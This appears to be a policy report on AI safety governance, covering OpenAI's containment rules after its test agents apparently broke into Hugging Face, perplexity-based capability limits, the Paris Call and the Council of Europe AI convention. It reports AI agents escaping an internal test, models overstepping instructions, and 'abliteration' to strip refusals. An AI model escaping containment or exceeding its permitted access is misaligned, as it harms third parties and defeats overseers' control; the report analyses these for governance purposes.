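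In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI followed with new rules on 18 November for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reported that training now runs without an internet connection and that work stops automatically if monitors detect a model reaching the internet. OpenAI can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

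### Pledge, law or self-interest?

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in September that the company's own pledge, the Preparedness Framework, requires it to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard (Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The August pause is consistent with that requirement. But the framework did not prevent the break-in, and OpenAI was rewriting the rules as well as deciding whether it had met them.

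American law did not directly set a point at which training had to stop, although California's act gave OpenAI a reason to follow the framework it had published. Lehane was still asking for laws requiring developers to notify anyone whose systems their models break into. Litigation came too late to explain the pauses. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The company published its containment rules two days later, but it had probably been preparing them for some time. The European Commission's inquiries and the prospect of lawsuits may still have encouraged it to put more in writing.

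Self-interest explains much of the rest. OpenAI's own infrastructure was also at risk, and METR's report mentions that it was later compromised. A company would want to keep agents out of its own systems even if it had promised nothing. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that internal standards had some effect, because it meant giving up revenue from a nearly finished product. Even so, customers may not want a model that oversteps its instructions, so self-interest may have contributed to that decision too.

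The investigation depended on OpenAI's goodwill. METR and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI by invitation. They took no payment but accepted free use of its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR stated that the company removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report identifies. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's plans to fix the problem. METR also acknowledged that it had weighed the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators.

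METR asked companies to log incidents like the Hugging Face one and have independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the company's findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of METR's report went further, arguing that neutral investigators should have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash, by law if companies will not grant it. Anthropic had reported similar escapes, so the problem was not limited to one company.

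### A shared limit on capability

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding its models at full speed for much longer. He hoped developers would voluntarily slow down until shared safety standards were in place, and wanted auditors, government agencies or international bodies to eventually enforce those standards. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* noted that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier.

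On 22 November he made a more specific proposal, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the piece that actually comes next, its average loss over $N$ pieces is

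$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

and its perplexity is $e^L$. Lower is better. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that its models gave to the correct next piece rose from about 37% to 47%. That looks like a small change for such a large difference in ability, so the exact position of a limit would matter a great deal.

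*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki's proposal sets no initial limit or starting date. Developers would agree on common tests and check one another's safety claims. Altman endorsed the idea at once. Publishing the figures gave competitors information about OpenAI's progress, but Pachocki wrote that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern.

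Anthropic replied on 4 December. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's loss curve but noted that each developer measures loss on its own private code, so 0.8 at one company is not comparable to 0.8 at another. A trusted outsider could solve this by running every company's models on the same secret text and adjusting for how each model divides text into pieces.

Kaplan's other objection, that developers who capped only pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous, is harder to answer. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have nearly the same pretraining loss of about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability because of later training. Pachocki also called for "other measurements", so the objection applies only to a limit on perplexity alone. Still, the simplest version of the proposal, a single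 number for everyone, would probably fail.

Perplexity still has an advantage over the computing power used in training, which is the measure in many existing rules. A METR commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A fixed limit on computing power would therefore allow increasingly capable models over time, while a limit on perplexity would account for the efficiency gains.

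Kaplan also wanted outside evaluators working inside the companies. The Rupture Brief found no outside checks in either Pachocki's essay or a later one by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Without such checks, each company would have to trust figures from rivals that have a strong motive to report a safe number.

### Do voluntary limits reward those who ignore them?

Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, argues that a company that sets a stricter standard than its rivals falls behind. Companies that retreated from unilateral pauses gave competition as a reason, which supports this argument. OpenAI's experience also supports it. Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause came at "a real competitive cost", though it lasted only 11 days. A year-long pause would put a company at a far greater disadvantage. At a staff meeting that month,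 Altman had discussed the idea of pausing in coordination with rival developers, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that agreement might be difficult.

In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), executives and researchers describe a race they cannot safely slow alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for outside evaluation, more coordination between companies and cooperation between governments, and leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, welcomed Amodei's proposal but called self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient". Agreeing in principle also commits companies to little. The Paris Call, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed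 in November, set no common limits.

One argument for pledges is that companies can act on them quickly. OpenAI stopped some training within weeks of the break-in, whereas eight years passed between the Chernobyl accident and the adoption of the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Legislators can also draw on pledges when they write later laws. California's requirement to publish a safety framework resembles what companies had already promised at Seoul, much as the 1994 Convention drew on earlier IAEA principles. Lehane defends industry standards because companies can start on them now and legislators can use them later. He adds that AI-accelerated research "demands more than voluntary commitments".

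This defence works better for testing, reporting and containment than for a promise to stop. Testing and containment are a relatively small burden on a developer and protect it as well as the public, so it may keep such promises even when rivals do not. A developer that stops loses more the further ahead its rivals get, and companies have already weakened the promise to stop. OpenAI showed that one company can hold back for a few days without a law, but there is little reason to expect such restraint to last for months.

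Whether pledges become law also depends on how companies respond when legislators act. The Future of Life Institute found that public reassurances from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. OpenAI has since become somewhat more supportive of legislation. In September it backed four California bills on safety assessment, auditors, child protection and gene synthesis, including some it had previously declined to endorse.

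Fauchet proposes that the leading companies first agree on limits and verification, then take the agreement to governments in Washington, Beijing, Brussels and elsewhere. This could save time, because the companies know best which measurements are practical, but they also have an interest in setting the limit just above their current models. An agreement between rivals to hold back their products may also be unlawful under competition law unless a government authorises it. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments, would have little reason to accept a limit that American companies had written for themselves.

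## Government principles, codes and summit declarations on AI

Governments began writing principles for AI four years before the White House asked companies for pledges. These texts are not legally binding, but some have support from nearly every country, and wording from one of them now appears in binding law.

### The OECD and UNESCO recommendations

In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It contains five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI systems. AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent, and be secure and safe, and the people behind it should be accountable. It also contains five recommendations for governments alone,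 on matters such as research funding and preparing workers. Eight non-members have also signed up, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026). In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's text.

The principles leave much to the judgment of whoever applies them. For example, the transparency principle calls for "meaningful information, appropriate to the context", which a company could claim to have provided with one paragraph or a hundred pages. A May 2024 revision made the safety principle somewhat more concrete by stating that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire an AI system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. However, the text requires mechanisms for this only "as appropriate".

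UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. Golpayegani and colleagues count 193 countries that back it, including China and Russia but not the United States, which was not a UNESCO member at the time. In places its wording is blunter than the OECD's, as in the provision that governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China accepted that provision although its police use facial recognition on a very large scale, which suggests that some governments did not expect the text to constrain them much.

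UNESCO's constitution is a treaty, and it legally requires members to submit the agency's recommendations to their own authorities and report on what they did. As with the Vienna Declaration on nuclear safety, governments must report on their response even if they choose not to follow the advice.

The OECD reviewed its Recommendation in 2024 and concluded that governments were implementing it and that it had become a useful reference for national policy. A committee of those same governments did the review, so it is weak evidence that the principles change anyone's behavior.

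### How a definition became law

The OECD text has most clearly influenced how laws define AI. Its 2019 version covered machine-based systems that pursue "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions. The US Congress copied that definition almost word for word into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020.

Generative AI then exposed two gaps in the definition. A chatbot produces text, which is not obviously a prediction or a decision, and a model can learn objectives in training that nobody wrote down. On 8 November 2023 the OECD's governing council added "content" to the list of outputs and changed the definition to cover "explicit or implicit objectives". The OECD doesn't explain why it calls 2023 a "window of opportunity" for the change, but negotiators in Brussels were then settling the text of the EU AI Act.

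The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act defined AI by a list of programming techniques. The final Act, in force since August 2024, dropped the list and uses nearly all of the OECD's new wording. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act also refers to systems that infer outputs from inputs for explicit or implicit objectives. The OECD definition, which diplomats and experts wrote for a voluntary text, therefore helps determine which companies can be fined in Europe or California.

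The OECD's definition of an AI system passed from soft law into binding law, as the IAEA's nuclear safety principles did with the 1994 Convention, though a definition is easier to adopt. It determines which systems a law covers but not what their developers must do, so EU lawmakers had to work out the prohibitions, tests and fines themselves. Agreeing on a definition is also close to a pure coordination problem. Companies sell the same software in many countries, so governments gain from using the same definition, and none gains much by secretly departing from it. The definition's success is therefore weak evidence that soft law can get a developer to do something expensive.

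### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, discussed generative AI at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023. By the end of the year it had agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, including finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping people recognise AI-generated content.

The G7 then asked the OECD to find a way of monitoring whether anyone followed the code. The OECD tried out a questionnaire on 20 organisations in the summer of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*, and launched it in February 2025. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, studied the first round. It had 39 questions in seven sections:

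- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks;
- how it manages them and keeps its information secure;
- what it publishes about its systems' abilities and limits;
- how it governs itself and handles incidents;
- how it tells users that content comes from AI;
- what safety research it does or pays for;
- how it tries to benefit society more widely.

Twenty-four organisations had sent in reports by late November 2025. Nine were Japanese, seven were American, two each were Canadian and German, and the other four came from South Korea, Israel, Denmark and Romania. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as three organisations with fewer than ten employees. No organisation from Britain, France or Italy had reported, although all three countries belong to the G7, so the French developer Mistral was absent. Companies in China could not take part because the organisers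 accepted reports only from organisations in countries that belong to the OECD or a related partnership on AI, or that back the OECD Recommendation.

The OECD set no page limit or fixed format, and the reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. Some wrote as AI developers and others as AI users. Several marked multiple questions "not applicable". A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers would struggle to tell from these answers which one tests its models more thoroughly.

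Nobody is responsible for checking whether companies' answers in their Hiroshima reports are true. The OECD receives and publishes the reports and analyses them as a group. Bogen and colleagues call for stronger verification and consider public reporting alone unlikely to ensure that companies manage risks well. An easy improvement might be to borrow from the nuclear safety reviews, in which governments question each other's reports in writing and then in person. Companies face no such questioning about their Hiroshima reports, though the OECD could organise it without a treaty.

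Analyses of the reports have mostly described what companies say they do. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* covered the first 20 reports. According to the press release reprinted in EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, it found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to test for risks, including deliberate attacks on their own systems. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the participants and found that they had joined for quite different reasons. Participants objected when the researchers suggested scoring or ranking the reports. Their objection is understandable, but a ranking is one of the few things that could embarrass an organisation that submits a poor report.

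The best evidence of an effect on conduct concerns what happens inside the companies. Filling in the questionnaire can lead departments to share information, and Bogen and colleagues think it may push less experienced organisations to improve their procedures. *Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also lists internal benefits that participants reported. But the participants were describing a process they had chosen to join, and none of the studies measured a company's practices before and after it reported.

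Even an accurate report can miss an important failure. OpenAI described its risk management under the framework the year before its test agents broke into Hugging Face. Open-ended questions about procedures are unlikely to reveal a weakness in a particular test environment.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* records 25 reports from the first round and invites more by 1 September 2026 for its next review. A second version of the questionnaire is also meant for organisations that only use or supply AI systems. This should increase the number of reports but may make them even harder to compare. At the start of 2026, 57 countries belonged to a group of governments supporting the Hiroshima process, more than twice the number of organisations that had answered the questionnaire.

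### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

While the G7 was writing its code, Britain invited a wider group, including China, to the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Later summits in the series gradually moved away from safety.

| Summit | Who signed the main text | Notable absences | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None of the leading AI powers | Severe risks from frontier models |
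| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU | China | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | United States, United Kingdom | Access to AI, sustainability, the public interest |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including China and the United States | None of the leading AI powers | Spreading the benefits of AI |

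At Bletchley, governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They promised to study the risks together but set no limits. In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement. Companies made their own safety commitments at the same summit.

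France was supposed to continue the work on thresholds, but its summit in February 2025 produced a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI with little in it about severe risks. Britain and the United States did not sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Britain refused partly because the text did not deal adequately with national security, while the American vice-president, JD Vance, used his speech at the summit to warn against too much regulation. CeSIA, a French nonprofit that works on AI safety, recalls in its commentary *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* that President Emmanuel Macron promised there that France and Europe would "accelerate", while governments made no significant progress on coordinating against risks.

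In New Delhi, the host organised the discussions around seven themes, which it called chakras, and governments endorsed voluntary projects, including a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. The United States signed this time. CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI") argued that companies and governments would inevitably abandon, bypass or ignore voluntary principles.

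More governments signed the later declarations, probably in part because the texts committed them to less. But Britain had also kept its guest list short, whereas India wanted as many countries as possible, and the American government changed between Seoul and Paris. The Bletchley declaration was the most alarming of the four, and both the United States and China signed it. Governments readily agreed that AI might be catastrophic when no numerical threshold was proposed.

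Governments at the Bletchley summit backed an international scientific report on AI risks, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the same time, other countries followed, and the institutes formed a network. As a result, several governments now employ people who can test frontier models, which almost none did in early 2023. It is uncertain how much of this the declarations caused. Britain, for example, had set up the team that became its institute months before the summit.

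### The Paris Call, clause by clause

By November 2026, Macron was talking about "real risks to our collective security". On 9 November, four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he held a meeting in Paris and by video with about 50 leaders, executives and researchers. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration that governments and companies signed together.

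Six governments and ten companies had signed the declaration on the first day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Hugging Face. The list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion.

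The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is meant to focus on misuse, particularly for cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that escape human control. The signatories also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository that "could" hold test methods and results.

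A standard format is potentially the most useful part of the clause because it would fix the main weakness of the Hiroshima reports. But the text gives no date for the framework and names no one to write it. Each signatory also decides for itself which findings are sensitive, and a developer would have good reason to withhold the worst results of a test for biological-weapons knowledge. The text mentions the network of government institutes as a place to make methods comparable. The United States helped to found that network, so American officials could contribute to common tests without signing the Call.

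The developer responsibility clause contains the strongest language in the document. The signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. How much this requires of companies depends on the standards, and it adds no duty to comply if an authority has not set any or if its standards are already law.

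Developers make specific promises of varying strength. They will disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of. They will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which is further qualified by "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer could probably use this wording to justify refusing all outside evaluators. Governments only recognise the need for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.

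The promise on shutdowns has fewer qualifications. Developers will put in place ways to stop any model operations within their control, during training and internal use as well as after release. The inclusion of internal use is relevant to the July attack on Hugging Face, which was carried out by agents in an internal test. The promise does not cover copies of a model that other people have downloaded, because these are outside the developer's control. For these, developers only acknowledge the risk from people removing safeguards, including by "abliteration", a technique that edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. Several of the companies that signed publish their weights, and the text also stresses the benefits of doing so.

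The third clause commits signatories to information sharing, reporting and early warning, but its details are much weaker than its heading. Signatories only "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way, sharing timely information about serious ones and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

Like the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, the Paris Call sets no penalty. The convention does specify whom a state must warn, with which facts and how urgently, but the Paris Call specifies no recipient, required facts or deadline. If an AI agent escaped from a signatory company's laboratory, the company could not find out from the text whom to notify. The clause's firmest promise is that governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels and protect them from retaliation.

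The French government's text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), mentions verification once, in a list of areas that urgently need results. The version on the Canadian prime minister's site omits that mention. The difference may be left over from an earlier draft. None of the three clauses creates a way to check whether a signatory has kept its commitments.

### Does the Call lack teeth?

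CeSIA's criticism of the Call, reported by Stanciuc, is hard to dispute, since the text contains neither a shared limit on risk nor a penalty. In its earlier commentary on New Delhi, CeSIA called for an international AI agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would set common red lines and verify that developers respect them. This remedy is less straightforward. CeSIA cites the IAEA's safety standards and inspections together, but the IAEA's compulsory inspections check for diverted nuclear material, not safety faults. An agency that could enter an AI laboratory to enforce a red line would need similar inspection powers, and therefore a treaty that the United States and China would accept.

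The organisers wanted results sooner. Macron said the participants had backed three priorities, which Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* summarises as independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents and accountability for developers. The declaration stresses "tangible and immediate results" and says that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. This approach has some merit, because two of the leading developers made promises about training and internal testing in front of several governments, and a treaty on the same points would take years. The declaration also remains open for others to join, and three more governments had done so within a day.

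But speed is a good defence of soft law only if the signatories act quickly, and a declaration that sets no dates gives up much of that advantage over a treaty. The organisers could have asked each company to name an emergency contact by the end of the year, which would have taken almost no effort and been easy for anyone to check. The missing signatures also matter more for some promises than for others. Anthropic and OpenAI can build shutdown systems whatever Google does, but they are less likely to delay a release for extra outside testing while Google, Meta and the Chinese developers have made no such promise in Paris.

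### Evidence of changed conduct

| Instrument | Adoption | Precision | Reporting | Observed change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation | 38 members and eight others | Low, except for definitions | Review by an OECD committee | Definitions in American and European law; no measured effect on developers |
| UNESCO Recommendation | 193 countries | Low, with a few clear prohibitions | Governments report to UNESCO | No good evidence |
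| Hiroshima code | G7; 25 first-round reports | Moderate | Public, voluntary, unverified | Companies report better internal coordination |
| Summit declarations | From 11 signatories to more than 80 | Low | None on compliance | Scientific report and testing institutes, partly under way beforehand |
| Paris Call | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list | Low to moderate | Promised for test results, not yet defined | Too early to know |

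Golpayegani and colleagues argue that such texts have had limited practical effect because they lack legal force. That may well be right, but their study compares the themes of 13 documents and does not measure what any government or company did. The claim that the texts work has no better support. To test either claim, researchers would need to know what a developer did before it accepted a principle and what similar developers did without accepting it. Companies rarely publish enough for either comparison.

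The Paris Call's shutdown commitment is easy to test. An outside evaluator could order each developer to stop a running model and time the shutdown. OpenAI published its 35-second figure for research models nine days after signing, although it had probably begun work on the system well before the Paris meeting. Running the same test at the other signatories, and at Google and Meta if they agreed, would show whether companies that made the commitment are any better prepared than those that did not.

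## The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the European Union, opened its framework convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention, which deals with AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is the first international treaty on AI meant to create legal duties, but it had not entered into force by early December 2026. Canada, Japan, Norway and the United Kingdom had all signed it before they joined the Paris Call in November 2026.

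The EU and eleven states from outside the Council of Europe, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Mexico, took part in the negotiations. Sixty-eight representatives of industry and civil society attended as observers, according to the explanatory report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024). The report explains the treaty but is not an authoritative interpretation of it. The negotiators took their definition of AI from the OECD's revised wording of November 2023.

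### What a party has to do

A party must have measures to keep AI consistent with its existing human rights obligations. It must also try to prevent people from using AI to undermine courts, elections and other democratic institutions. The treaty sets out seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Reliability is the closest of these to AI safety, but its wording is among the weakest, requiring a party only to take measures "as appropriate" to promote it.

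The articles on remedies are more concrete. If a public agency uses AI to refuse someone a welfare benefit, the state must ensure that the agency documents relevant information about the system, that the person can get enough of it to contest the decision, and that they can complain to an authority. These duties apply only to systems that could significantly affect human rights, and each state decides which systems those are.

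Article 16 requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must cover the whole life of a system and include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before first use and after significant changes. The treaty itself does not ban any uses of AI, but each party must consider whether to ban or suspend those it believes are incompatible with human rights.

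A government may be able to meet these duties without passing a law. Most of them are to "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing measures can be enough, and under the explanatory report, guidance and other non-binding measures can also count. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiating committee, told reporters that the parties wanted existing protections to apply to AI and never intended to create new substantive human rights, according to CoinGeek.

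### Follow-up without sanctions

Once the treaty is in force, a Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of the member governments, will monitor how the parties apply it. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference has no fixed timetable for meetings. It can make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the treaty. Parties that disagree over the treaty must seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The treaty does not provide for inspectors, or for fines or other sanctions for a breach.

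Each party must also appoint one or more domestic bodies to oversee compliance, with enough independence, expertise and power to do so. A strong national regulator could make up for much of what is missing internationally. However, the explanatory report allows these bodies to be part of a government body, so their independence will vary between countries.

The parties could still build a stronger review. They must adopt the conference's rules within 12 months of the treaty entering into force, and those rules will determine the format and process for national reports. They could copy the written questions and country groups used under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. But adopting the rules requires consensus, so a single government that dislikes scrutiny could block a stronger review.

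The European Court of Human Rights, which is also part of the Council of Europe, has no power to hear complaints under the AI convention. People in the 46 member states can already bring AI cases to the court under the European Convention on Human Rights, for example over police surveillance. The court sometimes consults other treaties when it interprets the human rights convention, so the AI convention might indirectly influence its judgments.

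### Companies, security, defence and research

Article 3 requires each party to apply the treaty to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the treaty's main duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, these can include voluntary measures. A government could therefore cite company pledges like those made at Seoul as its way of meeting this binding duty.

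The United States had reportedly pushed for a treaty limited to public bodies, and the choice in Article 3 was a compromise. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* also attributes the treaty's coverage of public and private actors to the setting in which governments negotiated it. The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

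Each party has to declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. Three had done so by October 2026:

- Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies.
- Ukraine will take other appropriate measures, which its declaration does not describe.
- The EU will apply the principles and obligations to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU, through its own AI Act.

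A party can change its declaration at any time. The negotiators expected governments that chose the looser option to develop their approach as they gained experience regulating companies, but a government can also switch from the stricter option to the looser one.

The treaty entirely excludes national defence, as does the Council of Europe's statute. It only partly exempts national security. A party does not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, whether a spy agency or a contractor carries them out, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. The treaty covers ordinary policing and the civilian uses of systems that also have security uses.

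The convention exempts research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The rule is sensible for a university laboratory, but the most capable models may stay inside a company for months before release, and some of the most serious incidents so far have happened at that stage.

Britain, Israel and the United States signed the treaty the day it opened for signature, and probably would not have if it had covered their intelligence services and armed forces. The treaty allows only one reservation, for federal states. A federal government that uses it must apply the treaty itself but need only encourage its states or provinces to do the same. If the United States used the reservation, the treaty would not bind California, whose law on frontier models is stricter than anything in the convention.

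### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed this position on 23 October 2026:

| Group | Signed | Ratified |
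|---|---|---|
| European Union | The EU, on behalf of the Union | 15 May 2026 |
| Council of Europe members outside the EU | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | None |
| Other states | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | None |

There was no sign of another ratification by early December. Albania was the latest country to sign, on 15 June 2026, and the Council of Europe (2026) counted it as the 21st signatory.

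The EU ratified the convention at a meeting of ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had consented in March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, 2026). Under EU law, agreements that the Union concludes also bind its 27 member states. But the EU counts as only one of the five ratifications required, and it is not a member of the Council of Europe. The treaty therefore needs four more ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. No EU country has signed separately, so these three will probably have to come from the 15 members in the table. If these four ratifications all took place in December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027.

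According to some websites, the convention is already in force. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) gives 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force and lists Britain, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified. But the Dutch record shows no ratification by Britain or Norway, does not list France as a signatory, and dates the only ratification to more than six months after the supposed entry into force.

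Some of the delay in ratification is ordinary preparation. Switzerland signed in March 2025 and was still consulting on implementation that October, at a workshop for which its Federal Office of Justice (Bundesamt für Justiz) prepared *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025). Even so, the Convention on Nuclear Safety needed 22 ratifications and entered into force only 28 months after adoption. The AI convention had one ratification 30 months after the Council of Europe's ministers adopted it in May 2024. Its loose terms attracted signatures from important countries, but those countries have not yet agreed to be bound by it.

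### An escaped agent and a failed grid

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in an incident that began in an internal test. If the treaty had been in force, with the United States as a party, the research exemption would have covered the test as long as the models were not yet available for use and the test could not have interfered with human rights. There would be a good argument that the exemption did not apply, because agents that get into another company's systems may expose people's private data. But this is easier to see afterwards, since a developer that believes its test is sealed off will also believe that it threatens nobody's rights. The treaty does not require anyone else to check beforehand.

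Even without the exemption, OpenAI's duties would depend on which option the US government had chosen, because OpenAI is a private company. The explanatory report recommends, where appropriate, built-in constraints that an AI system cannot override, but this recommendation appears in a comment on safeguards for people affected by AI decisions. Applying it to an agent that was never supposed to leave a test would stretch its meaning.

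A power failure fits the treaty better. The direct duties would cover a state-owned grid operator that relied on faulty AI, and probably a private one that provides a public service on the state's behalf. A long blackout in winter, or one that stops hospital equipment, also clearly threatens the right to life. Whether the duties applied to a private data centre that destabilised the grid would again depend on its government's choice under Article 3.

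| Provision | AI agents escape from an internal test | AI contributes to a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12, reliability | Applies only if the research exemption does not; measures "as appropriate" | Applies, but sets no technical standard |
| Article 14, remedies | Helps people whose human rights were violated, for example through a data leak | Unlikely to help customers who lost power for a few hours |
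| Article 16, risk management | Could require monitoring and documentation if the exemption does not apply | Requires measures against risks to rights, with testing "where appropriate" |
| Article 25, sharing information | Applies even to exempt research; no deadline | Applies if the effect on human rights may be significant; no deadline |

Article 25 would help most after an escape because it requires governments to exchange useful information, "as appropriate", about risks that arise in research. But it does not require a company to tell its own government about those risks, so the government may have no information to share. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents is much clearer about who must warn whom.

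For the electricity grid, the convention would mostly repeat in general terms what regulators already require in detail. It could still be useful in a country that has no rules for AI in control rooms, because the government would have to report what it had done. The convention would not cover a foreign army's use of AI to attack the grid, because it exempts defence.

### Can the parties tighten it later?

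Critics can fairly call the convention binding in form only. It resembles the 1985 ozone convention in obligation, precision and delegation, with legal force but vague duties and nobody to enforce them. The EU became the first to ratify by promising to apply a law it had already passed, so it could comply fully without changing anything it does. Ratification might make it harder for the EU to weaken that law later, but any party can leave the convention on three to four months' notice.

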